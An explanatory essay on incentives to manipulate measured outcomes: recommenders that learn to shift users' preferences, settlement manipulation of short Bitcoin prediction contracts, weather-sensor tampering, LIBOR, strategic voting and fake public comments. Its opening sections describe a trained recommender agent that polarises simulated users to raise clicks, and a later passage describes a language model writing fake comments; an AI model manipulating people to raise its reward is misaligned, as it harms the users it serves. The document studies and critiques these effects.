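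They trained a Q-learning agent to recommend 30 posts to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There were five kinds of user. A "strong left" user, for example, at first clicked on left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and on other posts with probability 0.1. Posts from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a maximum probability of 0.75.

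The strong left user's recommender would get 12 clicks from 30 left-wing posts if the user didn't change. If right-wing posts could push the user to the ceiling, the recommender could use 16 of its 30 recommendations on them and still get slightly more than 12 clicks.

The agent learned a strategy with three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested the user's political leanings. In the second quarter, it mostly showed posts from the opposing side, which made the user more partisan. It spent the second half showing posts from the user's own side. It used this strategy on both left-wing and right-wing users, but not on centrists, since the simulation gave it no way to polarise them. It also used the same strategy on users it had not encountered in training.

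A much simpler recommender earned similar rewards by choosing the first ten posts at random and then sticking to the most successful source. Tampering therefore gained the agent little, but repeated training runs kept producing it. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training may not find a harmless policy even when one performs almost as well. The comparison is slightly unfair, though, because the random phase also shows users some opposing posts and accidentally polarises them.

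The experiment's weakest point is its assumption about how people respond to opposing views. Earlier research had found that exposure to such views can increase polarisation, but when Meta's researchers showed Facebook users fewer posts from like-minded sources, they detected no such effect. A real recommender might have very little influence on users this way, or it might find other ways to influence them that nobody thought to simulate.

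### Estimating shifts before they happen

An operator would ideally learn how a new recommender will change its users before releasing it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to do this from existing records. They train a model on what past users saw and chose, then use it to infer how those users' preferences changed and to simulate how they would respond to a recommender they have never encountered.

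The method judges the simulated changes by comparing them with a set of *safe shifts*, changes in preferences that the designers have some reason to trust. One option is no change at all. Another is the change that would occur if users saw random items, which Carroll and colleagues call "natural" and use as a rough substitute for life without a recommender. The method then estimates how much users would have valued the recommended items if their preferences had followed a safe shift. A recommender that has changed users a great deal will score badly on this measure, even if it scores well by their new preferences.

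The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. They designed the simulation so that users with certain preferences were more predictable and engaged more. The table shows how four recommenders performed when the researchers knew exactly how users change.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By "natural" preferences | Total |
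|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender scored best by users' current preferences and worst by both safe standards. It had driven users towards the most profitable tastes. The one-step recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly. The penalised recommenders were trained on the sum of the three measures, so their higher totals were expected and are less informative than the loss of engagement. The penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30 per cent, to only about 8 per cent below that of the ordinary one-step version.

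When the researchers had to rely on the learned model of users instead, they overestimated the unpenalised long-horizon recommender's total as 8.91 rather than 6.33, but the penalised version still scored much higher. Real people would be harder to model, and the method requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. It also penalises any change outside the safe set, including changes that users would welcome.

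### Do deployed recommenders do this?

Large platforms have used reinforcement learning to plan beyond the next click. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite Horizon, a reinforcement learning system that Facebook described in 2018, and Carroll and colleagues cite work at YouTube and Meta that improved performance in real use. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) reports that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, which earns a click today but makes viewers trust later recommendations less. A recommender that optimises only the next click doesn't account for that loss of trust. A longer horizon can therefore discourage clickbait, but it can also encourage another kind of harmful influence.

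These publications show that platforms optimise long-term engagement, but not that their recommenders raise it by changing what users want. Field experiments come closer to testing this second claim, although *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that platform policies and short observation periods limit such experiments.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a week-long campaign in 2022 to get users of one of China's biggest short-video platforms to sleep. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips telling viewers that it was late and time for bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised these clips in the rankings for a randomly chosen group of users until each had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent, and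 use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities and had shown them too few celebrity videos to correct the estimate. In their account, the campaign supplied the missing data and the recommender then showed more such videos, but the clips did not change anyone's tastes. Changes in which categories appeared in users' feeds support this explanation. But people who click more after exposure could also be acquiring a taste, as with series B, and both explanations can be true.

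The size of the effect is another reason to replicate the study. The boost caused only about 16 per cent of the treatment group to receive a clip. If those people account for the whole effect, their use rose by about 13 per cent of the average user's total, which is a lot for one clip of under 30 seconds.

Evidence from X shows more clearly that a recommender can change people's minds. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement and moved political opinions to the right. The researchers estimate that the switch raised the share who prioritised issues important to Republicans by 4.7 percentage points, and the share who considered the investigations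 into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Users had begun to follow conservative activists while it was on, and they kept following them afterwards. This may help explain why the earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effect from turning the algorithm off. Neither party loyalty nor hostility between the parties changed on X. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift more quickly than deeper political identities.

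Shorter exposure seems to do much less. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on an imitation of YouTube, slanting the recommendations to create filter bubbles and "rabbit holes". They detected no polarising effect on attitudes. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. In a 2023 working paper, the team also acknowledged that academic experiments can detect only effects above a certain size. The null result is good evidence against sudden conversion by a few videos, but weak evidence about the effects of months of daily use.

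Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term *performative power* for a platform's ability to steer people through its predictions. The X experiment shows that at least one platform has such power over opinions. For this to be user tampering, the new opinions would also have to increase later engagement, and the algorithm would have to recommend different posts because of that. X's feed could have moved people to the right simply because conservative posts attracted more replies. To tell the difference, someone would have to retrain the recommender in a world where posts don't change opinions, which is possible only in a simulation. None of these field studies attempted this, so there is still no direct evidence that a deployed recommender has learned to tamper with its users.

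### Which changes are illegitimate?

Even perfect evidence of influence would not settle whether the influence was wrong. Series B might be a course in statistics that is dull until the fourth lesson, or a run of conspiracy videos. The click probabilities are the same in both cases, and so is the recommender's best strategy.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise the problem by letting a person's evaluation of events change as events unfold. In their example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates each exposure at −100, but once converted he rates each further exposure at +100. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him if it has at least three steps. They also prove a more general result for a person who has two possible sets of preferences and can't change back after switching. If the system could get a higher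 average reward under the new preferences than it ever could under the old ones, changing the person is the best policy over a long enough horizon.

Judging everything by a person's initial preferences would bind them to views they might later outgrow, even though it seems to solve this problem. If Bob already believed in conspiracies when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep him believing in them. This approach can even make people miserable. The researchers borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that followed his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there. Judging by final preferences is worse still, since it lets the system produce a person who approves of whatever it did.

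Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards and find fault with all of them. The most cautious allows influence only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as having no system. Bob's two versions disagree completely, so this standard doesn't let the system influence him. That might be right for Bob, but the same standard could rule out a statistics course because one possible version of a student hated the subject. Teachers and therapists also influence people, and the researchers find it somewhat reassuring that people help one another acceptably without a theory of which changes count as improvements.

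### Cutting the path through preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid the question by removing the system's incentive to influence preferences in any direction. They call preferences a *delicate* part of the environment, because designers cannot easily say which ones are desirable and a system could easily do harm by manipulating them. A *path-specific objective* credits the system for the effects of its actions along only some causal paths. A recommender would get credit for the clicks its recommendations produce directly, but not for those it produces by changing users' opinions.

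In practice this means scoring each recommendation as if preferences had followed a default course. In the opening example, suppose the default is a user who never sees series B. The system then scores every showing of B at 0.3, however many came before, so it recommends A, which scores 0.5, over any horizon. It gains nothing by changing the user's taste, but it can still respond to changes it didn't cause. If a friend introduces the user to B and the user comes to like it, the system can observe the new preference and recommend B from then on.

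The default may come from simulating a trusted policy, from a rule about how preferences usually develop, or from freezing preferences at their current values. Farquhar and colleagues tried all three in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. Each slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time. Context swapping, by contrast, reduced drift at first but eventually increased it.

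None of the three stopped the drift, because in this simulation people become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations changed them, and accurate ones changed them faster by showing the same topics more often. Removing an incentive to change people is therefore safe only if the changes that happen anyway are mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition *stability* and admit it is hard to prove. They give the example of a user for whom the most interesting content is also radicalising. A recommender with a path-specific objective would still show it, since the user would click on it today. A penalty on unsafe shifts might prevent this while also blocking some changes for the better.

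The approach also requires designers to have a causal map of how recommendations, opinions and clicks affect one another, and a way to measure opinions, which is hard. Experiments alone can identify the quantity the system should maximise only for effects a single step ahead. Beyond that, designers must rely on a simulation or further assumptions. They must also decide which parts of a person the system may try to influence. In their test, Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as off limits but let the recommender build users' loyalty to the site, on the grounds that earning loyalty through good service is fair. A platform accused of addictive design could also describe its methods as earning loyalty through good service.

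## Markets in which traders move the price that pays them

A recommender can raise its reward by changing the users whose clicks it counts. Similarly, traders can raise their payout when a contract pays according to a market price, because their own trades help set that price.

This section judges markets by the accuracy of their prices, though markets have other uses. If people who know that a harvest has failed buy wheat, its price rises, and bakers who know nothing about the harvest learn to expect a shortage. *Prediction markets* apply the same idea to events. A typical contract pays $1 if a candidate wins and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents suggests that the candidate has about a 60 per cent chance of winning.

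Other contracts pay according to the price of an asset. Two people who bet on the value of gold usually want cash rather than metal, and they need a price that neither can dispute. Their contract therefore names a *settlement price*, such as the last price of the day on a particular exchange. However, that price may depend on only a few trades.

In 1992 the economists Praveen Kumar and Duane Seppi modelled how a trader can exploit a contract whose payout depends on the price of an underlying asset. The trader takes a position in the contract, then trades the asset just before settlement to move its price. This is profitable if the gain on the contract exceeds the cost of the trades, and the trader needs no information about what the asset is worth. The strategy involves real purchases and sales, unlike spoofing, in which traders mislead others with orders they intend to cancel.

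In a hypothetical example, a contract pays $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute period at or above its starting price of $80,000, and a trader buys 10,000 contracts at 50 cents each. Ten seconds before the end, Bitcoin is at $79,990 and the trader is about to lose $5,000. The trader buys 20 bitcoins for about $1.6 million, which lifts the price to $80,010, and the contracts pay $10,000. The price then falls back, so the trader loses $300 reselling the coins and pays another $1,200 in exchange fees. The trader's net profit is $3,500.

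In general, a push is worth making when

number of contracts × $1 × increase in the chance of winning > cost of the push

Here, any increase of more than 15 percentage points would be enough. The all-or-nothing payout makes pushing the price much more valuable. A contract that paid the change in Bitcoin's price would have gained only $20 per coin from the same purchase.

### Bitcoin bets that last five minutes

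On 12 February 2026, the prediction market Polymarket launched a contract very similar to the one in the example. A new one starts every five minutes, day and night. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) treat the launch as a natural experiment. They compare trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, in the eight weeks after the launch with trading from July to early October 2025, before Polymarket offered any of the short Bitcoin contracts they study.

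Polymarket settled the contract on a feed from a service called Chainlink, which combines prices from many exchanges rather than using Binance's alone. A trader who moves the price on Binance can still move the combined price, because traders who profit from price differences keep the exchanges closely in line. Binance's price ended on the same side of the starting price as the official result in about 85 per cent of the cases the researchers could check.

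After the launch, large one-sided orders began to arrive on Binance just before each contract ended. Net order flow, the gap between buying and selling, rose by about 50 per cent in the last ten seconds, relative to the rest of the five minutes and to the period before the launch. Price movements in those seconds were 15 per cent larger, and about a tenth of the final movement reversed within the next ten seconds, which had not happened before the launch. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts settled by the same rule, but order flow rose by only about 7 per cent at the end of them, and the researchers found no reversal and no change in the size of price movements.

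The dates could coincide for other reasons, so Dai and colleagues also looked at when pushing the price would have been worthwhile. In about 6 per cent of the five-minute periods, the "up" contract still cost between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end, which meant the outcome was undecided. The rise in order flow was 3.9 times as large in these periods as in the others, and about a quarter of the final price movement reversed. There is no reason for ordinary Bitcoin news to arrive just when a small bet on another site is undecided. But most of the movement did not reverse within ten seconds, so some of the late trading may have reflected real information.

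To find the periods in which traders most likely pushed the price, the researchers divided the net flow in each period's last ten seconds by the typical ten-second flow earlier in the period. They labelled the tenth of periods with the highest ratios, 1,613 periods, as manipulated. The ratio doesn't depend on the contract's price or outcome. Net flow in the final seconds of these periods averaged $1.7 million, compared with $68,000 in the rest. The periods labelled as manipulated were more common at night and at weekends, when there is less trading and the same amount of money moves the price further.

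When one of these pushes went against a side with at least a 90 per cent chance of winning, that side lost 34 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent in normal periods. Anyone who bought the underdog at 10 cents or less in those 304 cases would on average have got back more than three times the stake. But this comparison singles out periods when a lot of money moved against the favourite at the last moment. Real news would also move money that way and cause upsets, so the 34 per cent figure alone can't prove manipulation.

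### Who gained and who paid

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so the researchers could calculate the profit of each of the 243,155 wallets that traded the contract. They labelled a wallet a manipulator if it took part in at least five of the manipulated periods and made a total of at least $2,000 in them. They labelled a wallet a market maker if it constantly offered to buy and sell and ended most periods with little at stake.

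| Group | Wallets | Total profit in manipulated periods | Total profit in other periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled manipulators | 821 | $8.2 million | $0.1 million |
| Market makers | 227 | −$0.6 million | $3.1 million |
| Everyone else | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

The first row is based on realised profit, not observed intent. The Binance records do not identify traders, so the researchers could not see whether the winning wallets had also placed the trades that pushed the price. Because they picked the wallets for their profits in the manipulated periods, the total for those periods had to be positive. The wallets' lack of profit outside those periods is also weaker evidence than it looks, since a group of lucky gamblers would show the same pattern.

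The $8.2 million also excludes Polymarket's fees and the cost of trading Bitcoin. The labelled wallets made an average of $5,096 per manipulated period. If their owners did make the Bitcoin trades that pushed the price, they would still have made money as long as buying and reselling $1.7 million of Bitcoin cost less than about 0.3 per cent of that amount.

Dai and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the late trading was innocent hedging by market makers. A market maker that has sold "up" contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, and can offset the risk by buying some Bitcoin. But once one side is almost certain to win, a small change in Bitcoin's price barely affects the contract's value, so there is little to hedge. Yet in these periods a third of the pushes against the favourite preceded an upset. The timing also doesn't fit hedging. In periods with an upward push, the market makers'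 exposure grew steadily, but net buying on Binance was still close to zero after 215 of the 300 seconds, and about $1.7 million then arrived in the last ten seconds.

Hedging may explain some of the late trading, but it is a poor explanation for pushes of this size, even though a market maker could in principle leave all its hedging until the end. As the last ten seconds began, the market makers together were short by about 1,350 contracts, so they could lose at most about $1,350. Near even odds, the textbook formula gives an enormous hedge, because a tiny price movement can decide the whole bet. If Bitcoin typically moves by 0.02 per cent in ten seconds, the hedge is about $2.7 million. Buying and reselling that much Bitcoin, even at a total cost of 0.05 per cent, would cost about as much as the market makers could lose without hedging.

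People can lose from manipulation without trading with a manipulator. In Dai and colleagues' model, firms that quote Bitcoin prices cannot tell whether a late buyer knows something or is trying to push the price up. The more often they expect manipulation, the less they raise the price after any late purchase. If an early sale has taken Bitcoin below its starting price, an ordinary late purchase would bring it back to that price when firms expect no manipulation, but leaves it slightly below when they expect some. In the paper's worked example, an "up" contract still costs 50 cents but pays out only 47 per cent of the time. The formulas imply that manipulators make only about 4 per cent of contract purchases in that example.

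The same caution makes Bitcoin easier to trade. Firms that are less afraid of better-informed buyers offer more at prices close to the current one, and the amount on offer at Binance did rise by about 5 per cent in the final seconds. A regulator that used ease of trading as a proxy for a healthy market would see an improvement, even though in the model the closing price becomes a worse guide to Bitcoin's value.

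### Settling on an average

The researchers posted the first version of their paper on 30 June 2026, and Bloomberg reported on it two weeks later. Polymarket announced a new settlement rule on 30 July. The five-minute contract settled on Bitcoin's average price over 30 seconds for a week, then over 60 seconds from 14 August.

A push that lasts ten seconds moves a 60-second average by only a sixth as much as it moves the price. In the invented example, holding Bitcoin $20 higher for the last ten seconds would raise the average by about $3.33. If the price would otherwise have been $10 too low for the trader to win throughout the minute, the trader would still lose the bet and would also have paid for the push.

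Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the switch with 79 days under the 60-second rule. They measured the favourite's chance of winning ten seconds before the end under the old rule and 60 seconds before under the new one. The table shows how often the underdog won when a large push in the last ten seconds favoured it, and how often it won in normal periods.

| Favourite's chance | Single price, push | Single price, normal | Average price, push | Average price, normal |
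|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 66% | 40% | 24% | 46% |
| 60–70% | 59% | 32% | 16% | 33% |
| 70–80% | 49% | 19% | 23% | 24% |
| 80–90% | 49% | 10% | 12% | 13% |
| 90–100% | 27% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

Some of this change would have happened without manipulation, because genuine news in the last ten seconds also counts for only a sixth as much under the new rule and so causes fewer upsets. The trading on Binance is the study's best evidence that people had been trading Bitcoin to win the contracts, because news about Bitcoin does not depend on how Polymarket settles its bets. Before the switch, the late rise in order flow was about 3.3 times as large in undecided periods as in the others. Afterwards, the researchers could detect no difference. Across all periods, the rise shrank from 30 per cent to 13 per cent and no longer came with larger price movements.

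The manipulators' profits also fell almost to zero. Using the same definition as before, the researchers identified 921 manipulator wallets in the 79 days before the switch. These wallets made $7.4 million in manipulated periods before the switch and $8,000 afterwards, when only 323 of them were still trading the contract. The fall exaggerates the effect of the switch, because wallets chosen for an exceptionally good run would probably have done worse afterwards under any rule.

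A later test, though a rough guide, suggests that luck and ordinary skill explain only a small part of the earlier profits. Under the new rule, the researchers applied their definition again to the periods with the largest flows over the whole final minute. They identified 184 wallets that made $1.1 million in those periods and even more in normal ones. Betting volume had fallen by more than a third, but that is not nearly enough to explain the drop from $7.4 million to $1.1 million.

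Manipulators could have adapted by spreading their price-moving trades over the full minute. A little order flow did move to earlier in the minute, but no more in undecided periods than in others, and nobody seemed to earn unusual profits from it. The data stop at the end of October, so manipulators might still find a way round the rule given more time.

Making the contract longer is another remedy. In the model, a push can decide the outcome only if earlier purchases and sales have roughly cancelled out. If informed traders place 30 per cent of orders, the chance of an exact balance is 46 per cent after two orders, 15 per cent after ten and 7 per cent after twenty. This decline fits the small rise in trading at the end of fifteen-minute contracts. But under either remedy, a trader with a large enough bet could still find even an expensive push worthwhile.

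US law requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Contracts that pay according to an asset's price are spreading. Kalshi, Polymarket's main competitor, added fifteen-minute contracts on gold and silver in August 2026, and US regulators have approved yes-or-no options on the Nasdaq-100 share index. Those options run for a week or more and settle in the exchange's closing auction, which combines many people's orders into one price. Dai and colleagues consider them much safer than the original five-minute contract.

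### Tampering with the measurement

Someone can change the outcome of a bet on the weather by warming the thermometer used to settle it. In early April 2026, Polymarket used a weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. The station's readings jumped unexpectedly on the evenings of 6 and 15 April, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). On 15 April, the temperature had peaked at 18.8°C and was falling when the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Humidity readings fell sharply at about the same time.

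The contracts for the two days attracted about $1.4 million in total, each drawing more than double the usual volume. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that one user won $14,000 on the first day. On the second, a trader staked $119 and made a $21,398 profit, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The trader had paid about half a cent for each dollar of the payout. Much as with the Bitcoin contracts, an outcome that traders had priced as almost impossible came true just before the bet closed.

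The case for tampering is strong but circumstantial. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the rise, and that the winning stake was 20 times the trader's usual one. The trader later deleted the account. Météo-France, the national weather service, told DL News that it had filed a complaint with the police based on sensor data and "physical findings regarding one of our instruments". People on internet forums suggested a hairdryer or a lighter, but nobody has confirmed the method. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* places the sensor on a public road.

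French police were investigating in April, but there seem to be no public reports of an arrest or charge as of early December 2026. The tampering is still only suspected, and a well-timed bet does not prove that the bettor touched the sensor.

Polymarket began using a station at another Paris airport, Le Bourget, on 19 April. The bets no longer relied on the suspect instrument, but they still depended on a single station. The middle reading of three stations would be harder to manipulate, because someone would have to warm at least two of them. *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity* (Mamudi, 2026) reports that the French gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket altogether in July.

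Temperature readings, like the census in Campbell's Chicago example, may have been trustworthy because hardly anyone gained by faking them, until people could win thousands of dollars by changing one. Pilots and air traffic controllers also use the airport's readings, so a false one could endanger people who have never heard of the bet. Markets can also settle bets using news reports. Insurance Journal mentions an Israeli journalist who said Polymarket users had pressed him to change a report about missile strikes.

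A much larger market once relied on numbers supplied by parties with a stake in the result. LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, helped determine payments on loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each working day, a panel of large banks estimated the interest rates at which they could borrow. An administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest. In 2012 Barclays agreed to pay US and British authorities about $450 million, after the authorities found that its traders had asked colleagues to submit rates that would benefit the traders' positions.

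In a hypothetical example, 16 banks submit rates and the benchmark is the average of the middle eight. If one of those eight banks raises its rate by 0.04 percentage points and stays in the middle group, the average rises by 0.005 points, which is worth $125,000 over three months to a trader with a $10 billion position. Discarding extreme rates does not prevent such a small change. Submitting a false rate is also free, whereas someone manipulating Bitcoin's price has to risk money in the market. US dollar LIBOR lost its panel of banks in 2023. Its main American replacement uses the interest rates on actual overnight loans, which are more expensive to distort.

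### Can manipulators make a market more accurate?

Research on prediction markets has generally been reassuring about manipulation. Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that manipulators can make prices more accurate, because they offer better-informed traders a profit. Suppose a candidate has a 40 per cent chance of winning, and a rich supporter keeps buying contracts at 55 cents to make the campaign look healthy. Anyone who knows the true chance can sell to the supporter and expect to gain 15 cents per contract. If the polling needed to find the true chance costs $10,000, it is worth doing once the supporter will buy about 67,000 contracts. Traders who expect such a supporter have a reason to do the research in advance, so the price may end up more accurate than it would have been without manipulation.

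Experiments give this argument some support. Dai and colleagues cite a 2006 laboratory study by Hanson, Oprea and David Porter in which other traders anticipated biased orders and discounted them, so prices remained accurate. They also cite a 2008 paper by Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf that combined a field experiment with a century of records from political betting markets. The manipulation attempts the paper documents moved prices only briefly.

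In a larger and more recent experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025, *How manipulable are prediction markets?*) made trades that randomly shifted prices in 817 markets and recorded the results every hour. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible after 60 days. Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders, more trading or an outside source of probability estimates. Presidential election markets have all three, but markets on obscure events may lack them. Rhode and Strumpf's finding may therefore hold for prominent political markets but not for prediction markets in general.

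The argument assumes that trading cannot change what a contract pays, so it helps little with the five-minute Bitcoin contract. An election contract pays according to the votes, so if the supporter pushes the odds too high, the people who sold at 55 cents still make money on average, at the supporter's expense. With the Bitcoin contract, a trader may correctly judge that a push has made Bitcoin too expensive, bet on "down" and still lose money to the manipulator, because the inflated price determines the payout.

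Traders can still profit by selling Bitcoin itself while its price is too high. The price reversals suggest that some traders did this, but much of the correction came in the ten seconds after settlement, too late to affect the bets. A seller also earns only the small fall in Bitcoin's price, while the manipulator collects the full dollar on every contract. Someone with a large bet on "down" would have more reason to oppose the manipulator, but would also be trying to move the settlement price.

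Election odds can also affect the election. In *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (NPR, 2026), Rajiv Sethi, an economist at Barnard College who has long studied prediction markets, says that such markets can become "a self-fulfilling prophecy". A candidate who appears to be losing momentum may lose support as a result. Morgenstern saw the same kind of influence in economic forecasts. The size of the effect depends on how strongly voters, donors and volunteers respond to the odds. If they respond strongly enough, a manipulator can win the bet as well as the publicity, and traders who correctly judged the odds to be false may lose their money.

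## Votes, ratings and polls

Votes, like settlement prices, come from people who care about the result. An election is supposed to choose what voters prefer, but officials can count only what voters put on their ballots. A voter who expects to get a better result by misstating their preferences has a reason to do so.

### When a false ballot pays

Under the Borda count, each voter ranks the candidates, and with three candidates a first place is worth two points, a second place one and a last place none. Suppose three of five voters prefer A to B and B to C, while the other two prefer B to A and A to C. The table shows the result when everyone votes honestly, when the two B supporters falsely rank A last, and when the A supporters respond by falsely ranking B last.

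| Three A supporters report | Two B supporters report | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B, A, C | **8** | 7 | 0 |
| A, B, C | B, C, A | 6 | **7** | 2 |
| A, C, B | B, C, A | **6** | 4 | 5 |

Honest ballots elect A, but the B supporters can elect B by pretending to prefer C to A. If only one of them does so, A and B tie on seven points, so a single voter gains from lying if a coin toss settles ties. When both sides lie, C finishes one point behind the winner, although all five voters consider C the worst candidate.

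In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that no change to the scoring can fully remove this problem. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers every method that picks a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If voters may rank the candidates in any order and at least three candidates can win, then either one voter always decides the result, or a voter can sometimes do better by submitting a false ranking.

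Dropping any one of these conditions can remove voters' reason to lie. With only two candidates, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. A lottery that draws one ballot at random and elects its first choice doesn't either, but a candidate with one supporter in a thousand could win it. Limiting the preferences voters can have may also help. Suppose a town is choosing a tax rate and each voter prefers rates closer to their own favourite. If the town adopts the median of the reported favourites and that median is 30 per cent, a voter who wants 20 per cent can't lower it by claiming to want zero.

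Gibbard also proved a broader result that applies to ballots such as grades or star ratings. Unless a single voter dictates the outcome or only two outcomes are possible, a voter's best ballot sometimes depends on how other people vote.

The theorem proves that voters can sometimes gain by lying, but not how often such lies arise or how hard they are to find. The B supporters in the example needed to know roughly how the others would vote, and a voter who guesses wrong can help elect the candidate they like least. Computer scientists have shown that for some voting methods, finding such a lie is computationally intractable in the worst case. But the worst case may be rare, and a voter may do well enough with a rule of thumb.

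### Neural networks as strategic voters

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, measured the difficulty of strategic voting by training more than 100,000 small neural networks to do it. In each simulated election, one network voted on behalf of one voter and everyone else voted honestly. The elections had 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates.

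The network was told how much its voter valued each candidate and given one of six kinds of partial information about the election, such as how many first-place votes each candidate had or who won each head-to-head contest. It then chose a ranking to submit. During training, the researchers worked out which rankings would have served the voter best and adjusted the network to choose them. They used networks of 26 sizes, reasoning that a lie only a large network can learn is harder to find.

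They scored each network by how much its ballots improved the result for its voter, compared with honest ballots. The score could be negative, because a dishonest ballot can make the result worse for the voter. They also calculated the score of an ideal manipulator who sees every ballot.

Several of the eight voting methods tested always elect the *Condorcet winner*, the candidate who would beat every other candidate head to head, if there is one.

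| Method | Who wins | How well it resisted the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The candidate with the most first places | Poorly |
| Borda | The candidate with the most points | Very poorly |
| Black's | The Condorcet winner, or the Borda winner if there is none | Poorly, apparently because of its Borda stage |
| Instant runoff | The first to get a majority as the candidates with the fewest first places drop out | Well, though an ideal manipulator could profit |
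| Nanson | The last one left as candidates with below-average Borda scores drop out | Well in only one of three kinds of electorate |
| Minimax | The candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest | Among the best |
| Split Cycle | Anyone unbeaten after the weakest result in each cycle of defeats is ignored | Among the best |
| Stable Voting | A Split Cycle winner, chosen by a rule that leaves fewer ties | Well with 11 voters, less well with 10 |

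The five-voter example suggests why Minimax and Split Cycle do well. When the B supporters falsely put A last, A still beats both B and C by three votes to two. A remains the Condorcet winner, so the lie that works under Borda does not change the result under either method.

The information available to the network mattered as much as the voting method. In two of the three kinds of simulated electorate, large enough networks that were given the winner of each head-to-head contest learned to gain from voting strategically under all eight methods. In the third, where voters and candidates were points on a plane and voters preferred nearby candidates, even the best networks could not gain under Minimax, Nanson or Split Cycle. The number of first places alone was much less useful. With six candidates, it allowed clear gains only under plurality. Opinion polls usually report little beyond first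 choices, so they may help strategic voters less than one might expect.

Holliday and colleagues also found that worst-case difficulty offers limited protection against manipulation. Finding an insincere ballot that improves the result for the voter under Nanson's method is intractable in theory when the number of candidates can grow, but the networks learned to find such ballots in small elections.

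The study is better evidence about voting methods than about how learned agents behave. The researchers supplied the right answers during training, so the networks did not have to discover by trial and error that lying helped. Nobody else in these elections voted strategically, and in an election with thousands of voters a single false ballot almost never changes the result.

### Inventing voters

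Gibbard and Satterthwaite assumed a fixed list of voters with one ballot each. An online poll or comment form often has no such list, so someone can add fake voters instead of misreporting a preference, which requires no knowledge of voting theory. Even a majority vote between two options, which gives real voters no reason to lie, fails if one person can vote a thousand times.

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules requiring internet providers to treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced about 8.5 million in favour of repeal, and a 19-year-old student had submitted about 7.7 million against it.

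Most of those comments repeated stock wording, which made them easier to spot. Language models can avoid this repetition. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health insurance programme for poor people. They made up more than half of all the comments that the government website received, and people who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the officials and withdrew the comments. Fake comments do less harm to an agency that reads comments for their arguments than to one that counts them, but the agency still has to find the real ones.

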